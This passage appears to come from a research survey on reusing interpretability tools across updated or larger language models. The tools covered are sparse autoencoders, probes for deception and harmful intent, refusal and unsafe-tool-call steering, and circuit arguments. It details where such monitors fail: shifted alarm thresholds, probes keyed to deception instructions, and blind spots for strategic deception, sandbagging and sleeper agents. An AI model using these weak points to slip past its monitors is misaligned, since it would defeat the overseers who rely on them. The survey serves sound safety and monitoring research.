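| An SAE's dictionary and labels | The new model represents the same properties in the same directions, after any allowed alignment, and the labels still fit | Reconstruction compared with a noise baseline, matches between single features, and blind relabelling of a sample | Auditors trust wrong labels and overlook features that only the new model has | The team trains and labels an SAE it didn't need |
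| A probe for deception or harmful intent | One direction still separates the two classes, and scores keep their scale | Detection of known cases and false alarms on harmless text, both at the threshold in use | The monitor misses dangerous cases but seems to work | The team has to collect labelled examples again, and the new model may run unmonitored until it has them |
| A steering direction, such as one for refusal | Pushing along the direction has the same effect on behaviour at a known strength | A causal test with random and shuffled-label controls, plus a check of ordinary abilities | Harmful behaviour continues, or useful behaviour suffers | The team has to estimate a new direction, which is hard if the new model rarely misbehaves |
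| An argument from a small model's circuit | The large model uses the same algorithm and has no other route to the behaviour | Interchange interventions in larger held-out models, and a search for other routes | The safety argument describes a mechanism that the large model doesn't rely on | Researchers give up evidence that would be very expensive to get from the large model |

A probe needs less than the other tools, because the direction it reads only has to keep carrying the information, whether or not the model uses that direction.

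### Dictionaries and their labels

In 2024, researchers trained SAEs on base language models and applied them unchanged to the chat versions of those models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises the main result. When the base SAE's reconstruction replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B, the model kept 98.85% of its next-word performance. With an SAE trained on the chat model itself, it kept 99.01%.

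The SAEs look more alike on this measure than on explained variance, which was 61% for the base SAE and 69% for the chat SAE. Both comparisons also exclude activations with unusually large norms. These were less than 1% of the total, but the transferred SAE reconstructed them very badly. On Gemma v1 2B, the transfer failed even with those activations excluded, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights more than usual.

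Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that feature labels are still accurate. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues where base SAEs reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse, but their features activated in different patterns than before. A team that reuses labels should therefore have blind raters relabel a sample of features on text from the new model.

Moving an SAE between models of different sizes requires a map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted "stitches" between models from the same family. A stitch is an affine map,

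*h* → *hP* + *b*,

that predicts one model's activations from another's on the same text. To use a small model's SAE on a large model, they mapped the large model's activations down, applied the SAE and mapped the result back up. Moving an SAE from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B in this way doubled the unexplained share of the variance, from 0.21 to 0.42.

Part of the loss is unavoidable because the transferred SAE can read and write only within a subspace no wider than the small model's layer. It therefore cannot detect anything that the large model represents entirely outside that subspace, which is where an auditor searching for dangerous abilities new to the large model would have most reason to look. Chen and colleagues also found that features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly.

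Wrongly deciding that a dictionary doesn't carry over wastes relatively little training, because the old SAE can still serve as a starting point. On a pair of Pythia models, starting from the transferred SAE took 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance. In the 2024 study, training the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens produced a chat SAE of similar quality to one trained from scratch on 800 million.

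A dictionary can also fail on the model it came from if the text changes. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a refusal feature that was found on chat data and failed to generalise to web text. More exactly, the original experiment compared two SAEs for the same small chat model, one trained on web text and the other on chat logs. The researchers already knew a direction in the model that controls refusal and tried to rebuild it from SAE features. One feature from the chat-log SAE did this better than 32 features from the web-text SAE.

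In the same experiment, an SAE trained on the base model with chat logs captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A team that trained its source SAE on chat logs and its target SAE on web text could easily and wrongly conclude that the target model had lost its refusal feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a study of whether models recognise answerable questions, also found that SAE features transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question within Gemma 2.

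### Probes for deception and harmful intent

Probes are already in use. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a statement by Kramár and colleagues that their research informed the misuse-detection probes in public versions of Gemini.

The largest test of reuse is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan trained probes for four properties on two language models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the same models, making 2,520 comparisons. Before the full run, Duan defined a probe as degraded if its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by at least 0.05.

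After quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, 1.9% of probes had degraded. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% had, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded in 57% of all comparisons and probes for refusal in 8%, so the fact that one probe still works is weak evidence that another does. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the information was still in the models but had moved.

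Tsatsos found that probes transferred much better from four base models to chat models and to reasoning models trained on another model's outputs. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the unchanged probe shifted by at most 0.027 on the main test set. Rotations of this size do little damage because, if nothing else changes, an unchanged probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, or about 87% at 30°. A team that rejected a probe because of a 30° rotation would probably reach a false "not shared" verdict.

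But the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes that transferred therefore detect alarming words as well as harm.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim measured false alarm rates across 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

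AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and every probe would have counted as healthy under Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim pre-registered parts of their study but label these counts as descriptive. The effect is still large enough to show that a team has to check the threshold directly.

The false alarm rate is easy to repair by resetting the threshold. In the first phase of their study, Shire and Kim did this using stored harmless prompts and no new labels, which brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A repair aimed at AUROC is not enough to fix the false alarm rate. Duan had used unlabelled text to map the updated activations back towards the old ones, and reported that this repaired all 111 degraded probes tested, counting a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. When Shire and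 Kim tried a map of this kind, the false alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases in each part of their study.

Transferring probes between independently trained models is harder because the models have no common coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid this problem in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of a few hundred reference inputs. Every model processes the same reference inputs, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be used on another's. The same-model probes' AUROC exceeded the chance level of 0.5 by some margin, and the transferred probes kept at least 85% of that margin on average.

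Transfer results varied widely around the average. For unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails data set, AUROC was 0.949 when the probe was trained and tested on the same model and 0.864 after transfer with the best source probe, so transfer preserved 81% of the margin above chance. For correct answers on TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so transfer preserved 58% of the margin. Transfer sometimes failed even though a new probe could easily detect the property in the target model, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the property is absent.

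It is often unclear what the original deception probe detects. The probes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but couldn't tell successful deception from failed attempts. They had learned to recognise the instructions that told the model to deceive, so even a probe that transferred perfectly would still be detecting those instructions.

Deception also takes several forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for one type of deception ranked among the three best detectors of that type in only 8 of 16 cases. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to make a probe work on unfamiliar kinds of deception within one model by restricting it to the directions that looked most abstract. For concealed insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap to a probe trained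 on the new data, but it closed only 25% for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

Evidence on whether deception looks alike in different models is mixed. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen, also using reference inputs, detects deception in two unrelated models, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. But the results across model families were less clear when the researchers controlled for prompt length. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Directions that revealed the misbehaviour carried over between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not between those with different base models.

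### Steering directions

A probe and a steering direction travel through a map in opposite ways. Suppose that *M* maps the target's activations into the source's coordinates. A source probe *w* can then score a target activation *h* by

*w* · (*Mh*) = (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *h*,

so the transferred probe is *M*ᵀ*w*. Steering needs a map *N* from the source to the target, and the transferred direction for a steering vector *v* is *Nv*. Either map can be poor while the other is good, so a successful probe transfer does not justify reusing a steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets out a way to test both, in which each transferred direction competes with the target model's own. It fits the maps on neutral text and measures their accuracy separately on text about the concept, which is a sensible precaution because a map that works on encyclopaedia articles may fail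 on dangerous requests.

Oozeer and colleagues showed in 2025 that learned maps can transfer safety interventions from smaller language models to larger ones. *PRISM* extends this to models that call software tools. It estimates a direction for unsafe tool calls in a small model, maps it into a larger model from the same family using only harmless inputs, and subtracts it there. The rate of unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B.

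Random directions of the same strength changed the rate by at most 1.63 points in the larger models, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. But when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B the other way, towards unsafe calls, a stricter control, a direction built from shuffled labels, had a larger effect than the transferred direction (46.5 points against 27.5). Part of the effect may therefore come from something other than the unsafe behaviour itself, perhaps a general property of requests that involve tools. The reduction in Llama-3.1-70B also ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged the answers.

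The transferred directions had no consistent advantage over directions estimated in the larger models. The researchers also chose the steering strength by looking at the larger model's behaviour, so even this transfer needed data from that model. That is probably unavoidable, given how much the required strength varied between seeds in McCann's experiments.

Different directions can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several refusal-related directions in one model that differed geometrically but increased refusals by similar amounts, including refusals of harmless requests. A low cosine between two models' refusal directions is therefore weak evidence against reuse. The decision should rest on the causal test, with refusals of harmless requests counted as a drawback.

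### From a small model's circuit to a large one

Arguments from small models to large ones have the least direct support. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object algorithm across sizes of Pythia, but it covers one simple grammatical task. In Qwen2.5 models, the number of heads needed to recall capital cities showed no steady trend with size to extrapolate.

The stitching experiments provide indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues ran the lower layers of a small model, mapped the activations into a larger model, and let its upper layers finish the prediction. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, close to the small model's 3.07 but worse than the medium model's 2.77. Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than the 2B model's 2.52 and the 9B model's 2.36. The larger models' upper layers can use much of what the small models represent,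 but they normally use more.

A large model may well contain the same circuit as a small one, but a safety argument often depends on the stronger claim that the large model has no other way to produce the behaviour. That claim is much riskier, because a larger model has more room for alternative routes. For example, if researchers know how a small model decides to refuse and want to protect that circuit in a large one, they also have to show that the large model can't bypass it.

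Components can also change roles between models. Chen and colleagues took a feature that makes an attention head in GPT-2 small stop attending to earlier words and transferred it to GPT-2 medium, where it had the same effect on one head but the opposite effect elsewhere.

A team could test such an argument one size at a time. It would describe the circuit in the smallest models, register predictions for the next size, and continue up to the largest model it can examine. Extending the argument to a still larger model would remain an extrapolation, but successful predictions at four sizes would support it much better than a detailed account of one small model.

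### Is it enough to test the target model?

One position is that nobody should reuse a tool on a new model until researchers have shown that the relevant feature or circuit is universal in a population that includes that model. The best argument for this is that a validation set contains only the cases somebody thought of, whereas knowing the mechanism gives a reason to expect the tool to work on other cases. In a related argument, Lee and colleagues say that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

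The opposing position is that a team should test the tool on the target model and need not care about universality. Duan recommends that fine-tuning should trigger a new validation by default. Finding that most models share a feature doesn't show that this particular model does. Universality is also not sufficient, since Shire and Kim's monitors went wrong even though they could still rank prompts. Nor is it necessary, because a probe that catches the cases it should is useful whether or not anyone can name the feature behind it.

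Direct testing has the better case when the team can collect enough realistic examples. If a probe catches all *n* known positive cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the same calculation as the bound on the share of held-out models that pass, applied to cases within one model. With 100 cases and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.95%. One miss raises it to about 4.7%.

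| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

As with held-out models, the team has to set the number of cases in advance. It should also use the alarm threshold that will apply in deployment, because moving the threshold changes the miss rate.

For common kinds of harmful request, 299 cases are easy to find because public test sets contain hundreds. A team that can find that many has little reason to wait for a universality study.

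### When known cases are scarce or unlike the real ones

Rare behaviour gives too few cases to estimate a probe's miss rate precisely. In one of *PRISM*'s validation sets, Qwen3.5-9B produced two unsafe tool calls in 2,560 responses. Even if a probe caught both, its miss rate could still be as high as 78%. At that rate of unsafe calls, collecting 299 cases would take about 380,000 responses.

Both unsafe calls also came from the same family of scenarios, so they were not independent. Suppose a team does collect 300 cases, with ten responses to each of 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5 within a scenario. By the formula for related models, they count as about 55 independent cases. With no misses, the bound is about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent cases would give.

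Staged examples are easier to produce, but the bound covers only cases like the ones in the test. Suppose that a probe misses 1% of deception that resembles the staged examples and all deception that doesn't, and that a fifth of real cases are of the unfamiliar kind. Its true miss rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%,

and no number of staged examples would reveal this. The concern is realistic. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* warns that deception prompted by instructions may differ substantially from the spontaneous, strategic deception that matters most for safety.

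Evidence of universality would help most when a team has few real cases from a new model, because it lets the team use cases from models that have misbehaved more often. Suppose a transferred probe either works, and misses 5% of cases, or is broken, and misses half. The team has only two real cases from the new model, and the probe catches both. If the team initially gave the probe a 50% chance of working, the chance that it is broken is still 22%. If the probe had already worked in 20 out of 20 earlier models, the lower bound on its success rate would be 86%. Using that as the starting probability reduces the chance that the probe is broken to 4%. If the probe catches ten real cases instead of two, that chance is below 0.2% from either starting point, so the earlier models hardly matter.

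This reasoning requires the new model to belong to the same population as the earlier ones. Developers usually change the data, the size or the training method between generations, so a successor isn't a random draw from that population. Such an inference could go wrong in the way that sleeper-agent directions failed to carry over between base models. The universality study should therefore hold out whole generations, not just new seeds, and check whether results from older generations predict those in the next.

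Universality also helps less when the available cases are unrealistic than when they are scarce. If every study relied on staged deception, researchers could show that 20 models share a feature for staged deception and still not know whether it is active when nobody has staged the deception. They would need documented cases of unstaged deception from at least some of the source models. A causal test could add evidence by showing that the feature contributes to the deception itself and not just to recognising the instruction to deceive. If no model has produced real cases, neither universality nor direct validation can quantify the miss rate for them.
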